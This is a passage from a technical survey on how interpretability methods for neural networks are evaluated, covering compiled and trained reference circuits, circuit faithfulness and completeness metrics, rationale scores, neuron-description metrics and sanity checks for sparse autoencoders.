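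Ordinary networks are much less tidy than compiled ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The counting network worked as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers produced different activations from the original's. The original program marks a number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. Because the program no longer describes the network exactly, it can't serve as a reference for it. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method.

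Even when the original program is known, an evaluator must decide how closely an answer has to match it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from compiled transformer weights. It reproduced the original exactly in over 30% of tests, and over 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. The paper counts every program that computes the same function as valid. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the network's output, but two programs can sort a list by different steps, and only one of them may match the steps the weights implement. Exact matching is too strict, because it also rejects programs that differ from the original only in how they are written.

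Researchers don't have to write their own programs for such tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Most weights in a compiled network are zero. To get something closer to an ordinary network, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains new transformers to follow a given program. It first assigns each step of the program to a component. In the counting program, for example, an MLP could compute the marks and an attention head could compute the averages.

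During training, they run the network on one input while replacing a component's activations with those from another input. Suppose the network reads x a c x, but its marks come from a a x a. The program would then output the running averages of 0, 0, 1, 0, which are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, so they train the network to output the same. They also replace the activations of components outside the circuit, and penalise the network if its output for x a c x is then wrong. When they left out this penalty, components outside the circuit often affected the output, so the intended circuit was only part of the mechanism.

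The collection has 86 networks, and the 16 main ones passed all of these checks on held-out data. But when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit had an effect. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth, a gradient method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, one of the three methods it beat here.

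The result may be clearer partly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because the networks had been trained until they passed every check. This could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly. ACDC's interventions also resemble the swaps used in training. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on leading language models. But a gradient-based method that fails here for lack of a usable gradient might still work on an ordinary network.

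### When the kind of known answer changes the result

Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested whether the choice of known answer affects which explanation method looks best. The first test used a grammatical rule. In "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the subject "A niece" requires "hasn't" rather than "haven't". The second test used the same kind of rule in more natural sentences that the models had written. In the third, the models named the main character of a book, and they should have needed the book's title to do so.

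Serrano compared two gradient methods, one that uses the size of the gradient for each word piece and one that multiplies the gradient by the input. Each method's score is the share of the preceding text that a user would check, in the method's order of importance, before reaching part of the known answer, so a lower score is better.

| Model and known answer | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random order |
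|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, grammar, artificial sentences | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, grammar, natural sentences | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, book titles | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, grammar, artificial sentences | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, grammar, natural sentences | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, book titles | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

For these two models, gradient size does better than the other method on both grammar tests, but both methods do worse than a random order on book titles. For a third model, OLMo, neither method clearly beats a random order on any test. Serrano concludes that artificial sentences may be acceptable, but that the known answers should resemble what users will want to find in practice.

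The grammar and book tests differ in more than subject. In the grammar tests, the methods explained why the model preferred one verb form to another, while in the book test they explained why it predicted a name, without comparing that name to an alternative. The text before the name was also longer, although Serrano found that this did not account for the change. Mistral's book test had only 38 sentences.

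The known answer in the book test is also less certain. One of Mistral's sentences gives Patrick Rothfuss as the author of *The Name of the Wind* before naming its hero, Kvothe. The author's name might have been enough for the model to produce "Kvothe", but the reference includes only words from the title.

### An automatic reference for word alignment

SilverAlign builds alignment references by a kind of ablation. Google Translate turns "He buys football shoes" into "Er kauft Fußballschuhe". A language model then generates five replacements for one English word, and Google Translate translates each new sentence. Replacing "football" with "tennis" or "running" changes only "Fußballschuhe", which becomes "Tennisschuhe" or "Laufschuhe", so the method links "football" to "Fußballschuhe". It also links "shoes" to "Fußballschuhe", because replacing "shoes" with "shorts" gives "Fußballshorts".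 The method accepts a link only if at least four of the five new translations are the same length as the original and all of those differ from it in the same single word.

These rules discard most words. From 508 sentences in an English-German reference, the method produced 480 links, while people had drawn about 11,000. Koksal scores programs only on the words with automatic links, which are probably the clearer cases. The scores are therefore much higher than on human references, and useful only for comparisons. Larger automatic references, made from 50,000 news sentences, had tens of thousands of links.

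To test whether automatic and human references rank methods alike, Koksal ran one alignment program with up to eight ways of splitting text into words or word pieces. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of scores, excluding English-Hindi, which has only 90 human-aligned sentences. But over the same eight language pairs, the plotted correlations average about 0.53 for the small references and about 0.87 for the larger ones. Part of the gap comes from Finnish-Greek, whose correlation is −0.62 in one chart and 0.93 in the other, although both charts should use the same automatic reference for that pair.

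These settings seem to rank much the same under the larger references as under links made by people. This is useful for choosing settings in a language without a human reference, but the experiment did not compare different alignment programs.

### A circuit found by hand

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a natural model, so researchers have often tested circuit-finding methods against circuits that people worked out by experiment. One of the most studied is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In a simplified version of the circuit, one kind of attention head detects that "John" appears twice, and a second passes this information to a third, the name movers, which promote every name except the repeated one.

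The full circuit, which Kevin Wang and others published in 2022, also has backup name movers, heads that contribute little in normal use but take over when researchers disable the main name movers. A method that leaves out the backups has lower recall against the published circuit, even though it may have described an undisturbed run of the model correctly. A method that disables one head at a time may instead leave out a main name mover, because the backups compensate for its removal. Whether the backups belong in the reference depends on whether it should describe what the model normally does or everything that could produce the behaviour.

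A circuit found by hand can also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues point out that such circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so they may not be the ones the model actually uses. Lindner and colleagues cite the induction circuit as another example. Later work found that the original account needed changes even for small attention-only models.

InterpBench includes a network trained to contain the simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Its circuit is known, but it has no backup heads, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail to handle the backup heads in GPT-2.

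### Many circuits for one behaviour

Using a reference circuit assumes that there is one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two versions need different gates. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 readings that fitted its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

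This test is lenient, because a circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily what the whole network uses. But Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, testing the matches by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was 38, and with five it was 910,000. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four. Large language models perform far more than four tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also far larger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209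 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not extend to language models, but think that anyone who believes this should show why.

They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well, just as two formulations of classical mechanics give identical predictions. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Having several valid circuits is still a practical problem for a benchmark, because a method that finds one of them may score badly if the benchmark uses another as its reference.

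### Required and permitted components

Word alignment annotators handled multiple right answers by labelling links Sure or Possible. The same scheme for circuits would label a component required if it is in every valid circuit, and permitted if it is in at least one.

A made-up XOR network shows why this fails. It has four hidden units, which detect "A or B", "A and B", "only A" and "only B". The output unit subtracts the "A and B" signal from the sum of the other three and fires if the result is above zero. Two small circuits can each compute XOR alone. One uses "A or B" and "A and B", and the other uses "only A" and "only B". They share only the output unit, so that unit is required and all four hidden units are permitted.

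The table gives scores for several proposals, all of which include the output unit. "Best match" is the balanced F-measure between a proposal and whichever of the two small circuits is closer to it.

| Hidden units proposed | What the circuit computes | Alignment error rate | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B", "A and B" | XOR | 0 | 1.00 |
| "only A", "only B" | XOR | 0 | 1.00 |
| "A or B", "only A" | OR | 0 | 0.67 |
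| None | Always false | 0 | 0.50 |
| "A or B", "only A", "only B" | OR | 0 | 0.86 |
| All four | XOR | 0 | 0.75 |

Every proposal has a perfect alignment error rate, including the three that don't compute XOR. Lambert and Castell found the same flaw in Possible links.

Keeping the valid circuits separate and scoring against the closest one helped with rationales and feature descriptions, but it isn't enough here. The circuit with "A or B", "only A" and "only B" scores 0.86 although it computes the wrong function, while the full network scores 0.75. Adding one unit to a working circuit broke it, so a circuit can be close to a valid one and still not work.

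Removing one unit at a time from the full network also misleadingly makes "A and B" look essential, because the network stops computing XOR only when that unit or the output unit is removed. The second circuit computes XOR without "A and B". The full network needs the unit only to cancel "A or B" when both inputs are true.

### Scoring circuits by running them

A circuit has an advantage over a word alignment, because researchers can run it and see what it does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use this to score circuits in natural models without a reference circuit. They keep the proposed circuit *C* as it is and give every other component the activations it would have on a contrasting input, such as a sentence in which a different name is correct. They then calculate

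$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the contrasting one, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points and the fully replaced model favours the other name by 4. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2 points scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

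The result depends on the size of the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits that keep different shares *k* of the model's connections, from 0.1% upwards. They summarise the curve with two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR gives high scores to circuits that favour the right answer, even when they favour it more strongly than the model does. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. CMD is better for describing a model that also contains components working against the right answer.

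Under this approach, both small XOR circuits pass and the mixtures fail, without anyone having to list the valid circuits. The scores can't show which valid circuit the model relies on, or whether it uses both. They also depend on the contrasting input. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which may need a different circuit.

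In the first results, methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that learn which components to keep were the best at finding circuits. A separate part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside a model. On that test, a method trained with labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from a public contest on the same benchmark. The table compares some of the methods on the indirect object task. The first column gives the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, measured on a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

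| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | GPT-2, CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | – |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
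| Combination of four methods | – | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The contest entry that combines four methods has the best CPR here, at 2.43. But a CPR that high means its circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they can't accurately describe GPT-2. Its CMD of 0.03 must come from a different set of circuits. Several older methods had already reached a CMD of 0.03 on this task, which left little room for improvement.

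Attribution patching with average activations comes second on the known circuit but last among the non-random methods on GPT-2. The two scores measure different things, since a method can find most of the right connections and still miss a few that the behaviour depends on. The GPT-2 test also replaces activations with those from a contrasting input, which may favour methods that do the same. The contest's results table has no known-circuit scores for the new entries, so we can't tell from it whether circuits that reproduce GPT-2's behaviour better are also closer to its mechanism.

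## Tests of interpretability scores against answers known to be bad

Goutte and colleagues exposed the flaw in the alignment error rate (AER) with a bad answer that gets a perfect score. The answer contains only the Sure links, which are about 23% of the reference. Researchers can test interpretability scores the same way, by scoring an answer they know is bad.

If the bad answer scores well, the formula may be flawed. AER's formula doesn't count the other 77% of the links as missing, even though the reference contains them. A second number, such as the share of all links found, would reveal the gap. But the experiment behind a score may also measure something other than what researchers want to know, and a better formula won't fix that.

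### Circuits that keep the behaviour

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small chooses the indirect object with a circuit of 26 attention heads. To test its faithfulness, they ablated everything else and calculated how much of the model's preference for the right name remained:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%$$

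Here *M* is the full model's output score for a name and *F* is the score with only the circuit intact. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above the other name and the circuit scores her 2 points above it, the circuit recovers 50%. The formula that Mueller and colleagues use measures from the fully ablated model's score instead of from zero. If the ablated model scores "Mary" 4 points below the other name, the same circuit recovers 75%.

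Under both formulas the whole model is a perfect circuit, although it explains nothing, so size has to count. A small circuit can also score perfectly while leaving out half of the mechanism. In the made-up XOR network, either of two pairs of hidden units can compute XOR alone, so each pair has a faithfulness of 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a measure of completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest:

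$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour. If we remove one pair of units from the XOR network, the other pair still computes XOR, so the removed pair has a completeness of 1, the worst value. The whole network has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, but its size shows that it is also a bad answer.

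They don't expose a circuit made of components that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure how much of a task's performance disappears when they replace the circuit's activations, which they call "kill", and subtract the average damage to other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

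If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the performance on indirect objects and an average of 80% on the other tasks *T*, the net score is only 0.10.

### Averaging over circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues' CPR score averages faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and their CMD score averages its distance from 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that both scores give circuits with 1 to 2% of the components the same weight as circuits with 50 to 51%. The table compares two hypothetical methods.

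| Behaviour recovered | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% with any circuit above 1% of the model | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Nothing up to 5% of the model, then 105% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both scores favour the second method, even though it is useless for finding a circuit with 2% of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pair of curves in a real language model and proposed a score that gives small circuits more weight.

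*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) shows that an average can also hide a reversed ranking at high faithfulness. It compares a normally trained model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The normal model has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 against 0.60, but it needs a larger circuit to reach 90 or 95% faithfulness. Publishing the circuit size needed at several levels of faithfulness would reveal the reversal.

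Mueller and colleagues also want CMD to reward methods for finding components that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that finds these components gets a worse CMD, because adding them to a circuit lowers its faithfulness.

Another check is to compare a circuit with random ones, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) did for six published circuits. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But removing a published circuit did not always do more damage than removing a random one of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of equal size. This kind of comparison can reject a worthless circuit, but it can't help choose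 among the circuits that pass.

### One circuit with scores below 0% and above 100%

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation. No two of seven earlier studies made all six choices the same way.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference. They ablated whole components at the word positions where the circuit didn't use them, replacing each activation with its average over prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Using activations from one other prompt instead of an average tended to lower it, as did ablating at every word position. Some combinations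 of choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The published circuit specifies both connections and positions, but the ablation that matches that specification most closely gave a median score well over 100%.

The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two prompts' ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios.

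A circuit can also get a perfect average score while being wrong on every prompt. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 points on each of two prompts, while the circuit favours it by 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 4, so the circuit recovers 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Reporting the spread of the scores as well as their average fixes this problem.

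We can't use a second number to decide which ablation is right, because the ablation partly defines the task. For example, the compiled program that calculates the share of "x" so far has an attention head that needs to know each letter's position, and positions are the same in every input. The connection that carries this information looks unnecessary when we replace its activations with those from another input, since nothing changes, but essential when we replace them with zeros, since that destroys the information.

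An earlier comparison tested three circuit-finding methods that swap activations between inputs, but scored them against the connections needed when activations are set to zero. None of the methods fully recovered the expected circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections, and used the circuit needed under swapping as the reference. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. For the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zeroing activations if a researcher wants to include whatever makes the model produce a name, and replacing activations with their averages if the researcher takes that as given.

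An easier test may also lead researchers to worse circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, swapping in activations from other inputs made good scores much easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits. Using average activations instead gave more complete circuits.

The result also depends on whether the rest of the model can compensate for the ablation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main name movers in GPT-2, the preference for the right name fell by only 0.14, because the backups took over. Ablating the backups lowered it by 0.74, which makes them look more important than the heads they replace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held various later components at their original values to prevent compensation, and the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Both measurements are correct,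 but only the second reflects the main heads' role in normal use.

### Texts with words removed

DeYoung and colleagues score a rationale on comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed from the input, and sufficiency, which is how much confidence drops when the rationale is the only input. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

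Suppose a model calls a film review negative with a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.70 without the word "tedious", 0.90 with "tedious" alone and 0.50 for an empty text. The rationale "tedious" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Marking the whole review as the rationale scores better on both, at 0.45 and 0, but explains nothing. Offering the whole model as a circuit has the same flaw. For rationales, reporting the length or fixing it in advance solves the problem.

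Using both sufficiency and comprehensiveness helps detect incomplete rationales. If a review contains "dull" and another word, and either is enough for the model's prediction, marking only one of them gives a good sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score near zero.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise the more serious objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the model's training data, which contains only complete texts. The model's response then depends partly on its default answer and on the random weights it started from. If a model gives every fragment a 0.90 probability of being negative, any rationale for our review has a sufficiency of 0.05, including one that marks only "the". Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words and found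 that some gave the model stranger inputs than others, so choosing the method carefully reduces the problem.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's developers can exploit this to greatly improve both scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. The method works because rationales, texts without their rationales and complete texts look different, so a model can treat each differently.

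For example, a model could answer normally when it sees a complete review or a few isolated words, but lower the probability of its answer from 0.95 to 0.05 whenever a long text has gaps. Any short rationale, even one chosen at random, would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0. Both scores would be excellent but meaningless, so checking the two together would not reveal the problem. Hsia and colleagues also inflated a newer set of scores, EVAL-X, with explanations that secretly encode the answer, although EVAL-X was designed to prevent this.

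One fix changes the model instead of the score. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that models that fill in hidden words are usually trained with only 12 or 15% of the words hidden, while these tests can hide anything from none to all. It fine-tunes the model on texts with words hidden, then checks statistically that the test inputs resemble what the model was trained on. This makes the scores easier to trust, but only for models trained this way.

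### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that showing raters only the inputs that activate a feature most measures just the recall of its description. If *A* is the set of inputs that activate the feature and *D* the set that fits the description, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|D|}$$

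For a neuron that responds to dogs and cats, the label "animal" has perfect recall, so recall can't distinguish it from "pet". Precision has the opposite weakness, since "dog" gets a perfect score despite leaving out cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of interpretability scores. Both start from labels showing which inputs fit the best description of a neuron. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles their number by labeling random inputs too, as if the description were too broad. A reliable score should fall by at least 0.001 of its range in both cases, and a score passed if it did so for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real vision and language models, and on ideal neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

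The table adds a worked case in which a feature is fully active on 100 of 10,000 passages and inactive on the rest. The narrow description fits 50 of those 100 passages, and the broad one fits all 100 plus 100 others. A correct description would score 1 in every row. The last two columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell.

| Score | Narrow description | Broad description | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
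|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Difference in average activity | 0.995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced F-measure | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random passages | about 0.58 | usually 1.00 | 87.8% | 60.3% |

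Accuracy counts every passage on which the description and the feature agree. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passages where the feature is active with the accuracy on passages where it is inactive. The difference in average activity compares passages that fit the description with those that don't.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: the F-measure, correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap of *A* and *D* divided by their union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work badly for rare features. If a feature is active on only one passage in 10,000, a description twice as broad as the feature lowers accuracy by only 0.0001. This is a practical problem because SAE training encourages features to be active rarely.

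Researchers can fix the failure of recall or precision alone by reporting both or combining them in an F-measure. The failure in the last row of the table comes from the sample. To save money, researchers often take half of their test passages from those that activate the feature most and half at random. In our case, 25 random passages include an average of only 0.25 passages from the 100 that the broad description wrongly covers. The sample therefore usually contains no evidence of the mistake, and no formula can detect it. A larger sample, or one that deliberately includes passages fitting the description, would reveal it.

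Writing new passages from the description creates the opposite problem. It shows whether passages that fit activate the feature, but not what else does.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out the right descriptions for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every right description outscored every wrong one. It dropped to 0.66 with top and random sampling.

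### Randomised networks

A description score can be misleadingly high for a bad description of a good feature, or for a feature that training never produced. Researchers check for the second problem by applying the same method to a network with random weights.

Adebayo and others introduced this check for attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For a simple function *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. If a method's heat-map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it can't show what the network has learned. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed.

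A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and gave a clearly different map for a network with random weights. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

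In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to SAEs trained on the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

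The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been right. Many of these features respond to one word or a few, and a description such as "active on this word" predicts their activity accurately even if training did not produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of error a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. The paper is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

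A second number helps here. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where *p* is the share of the activity that falls on word *w*. A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay lower. The control had high entropy too, so entropy is no use alone, but only the trained networks combined good descriptions with high entropy.

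Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear difference in description scores, and their own smaller models also showed a larger gap. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. In a forum thread about the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one reply cites other researchers who considered the result valid but partly due to how the descriptions were produced and scored.

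*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high description scores for a random network, this time GPT-2. But the random network's features did not recur when SAEs were retrained on it from different starting points. The paper therefore proposes stability as a further measure.

### Randomised autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored close to a fully trained SAE on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), finding a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

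That version was not very random, however, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees and the part of the SAE that determines when a feature is active was trained without restriction. Versions with completely frozen parts scored lower, at about 0.6 for reconstruction and mostly around 0.6 for editing. They still did nearly as well at finding concepts, probably because a few of an SAE's tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

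The description scores may also have been too lenient. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy here equals balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test.

Their evidence against reconstruction as a measure of success is stronger, because it comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features. Reconstruction quality is the share of variance explained,

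$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where *x̂* is the SAE's version of the activation *x* and *x̄* is the average activation. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them had found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth 43%. Reporting the share of true features found would expose the problem, but nobody can calculate that for a real language model.

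Some scores do pass tests of this kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used images that people had labelled to compare trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores that match features to the labels dropped sharply for the untrained SAE and the random activations, while an existing score called MS barely changed.

The choice of bad answer also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physical equations, and counts a result only if it beats 95% of the results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Shuffling a concept's values across locations was too easy a test, because every smoothly varying concept passed it.

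Comparisons with random networks needn't take much computation. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a weak test, since several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all pass it.

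## Whether better interpretability scores make the tools more useful

Fraser and Marcu judged alignment scores by whether the better-scoring alignments gave better translations. Interpretability researchers can similarly test whether better-scoring tools do better at a practical task, such as spotting harmful requests, changing a model's behaviour or finding a flaw that someone has planted in it.

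A phrase-based translation system needed a word alignment from somewhere, so researchers could only compare one alignment with another. Interpretability tools are different because people can do many of the intended jobs without them. For instance, you can make a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it to. An outcome experiment can therefore test whether a tool with a better score does a better job, or whether the job needs the tool at all. Many of the best-known results are about whether the tool is needed, so we can learn little from them about the scores.

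### Two hundred autoencoders

Developers of SAEs have mostly compared designs by how well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations with a given number of features active. One measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where *H*orig is the model's usual error in predicting the next word, *H*\* is its error when researchers substitute the SAE's reconstruction, and *H*₀ is its error when they set the activations to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 95%.

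In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time, and still explain nothing. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models and scored them on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. They delete the 20 features most closely tied to gender and check how much better the classifier recognises professions. Another tests whether changing a few features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

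Reconstruction was a fairly good guide to the worst type of SAE, but not to the best type. The oldest type, ReLU, had the worst reconstruction and also came last on four of the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. Yet they did best on five of the eight measures over the range of sparsity that researchers normally use.

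Increasing the number of features in an SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 also generally improved both reconstruction and the scores of the feature descriptions, but for most types of SAE, it made deleting the gender features less effective. A developer who chose an SAE by either of the usual scores would have picked the larger one, which was worse at isolating a concept. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large SAEs split a concept across many narrow features, so deleting 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place.

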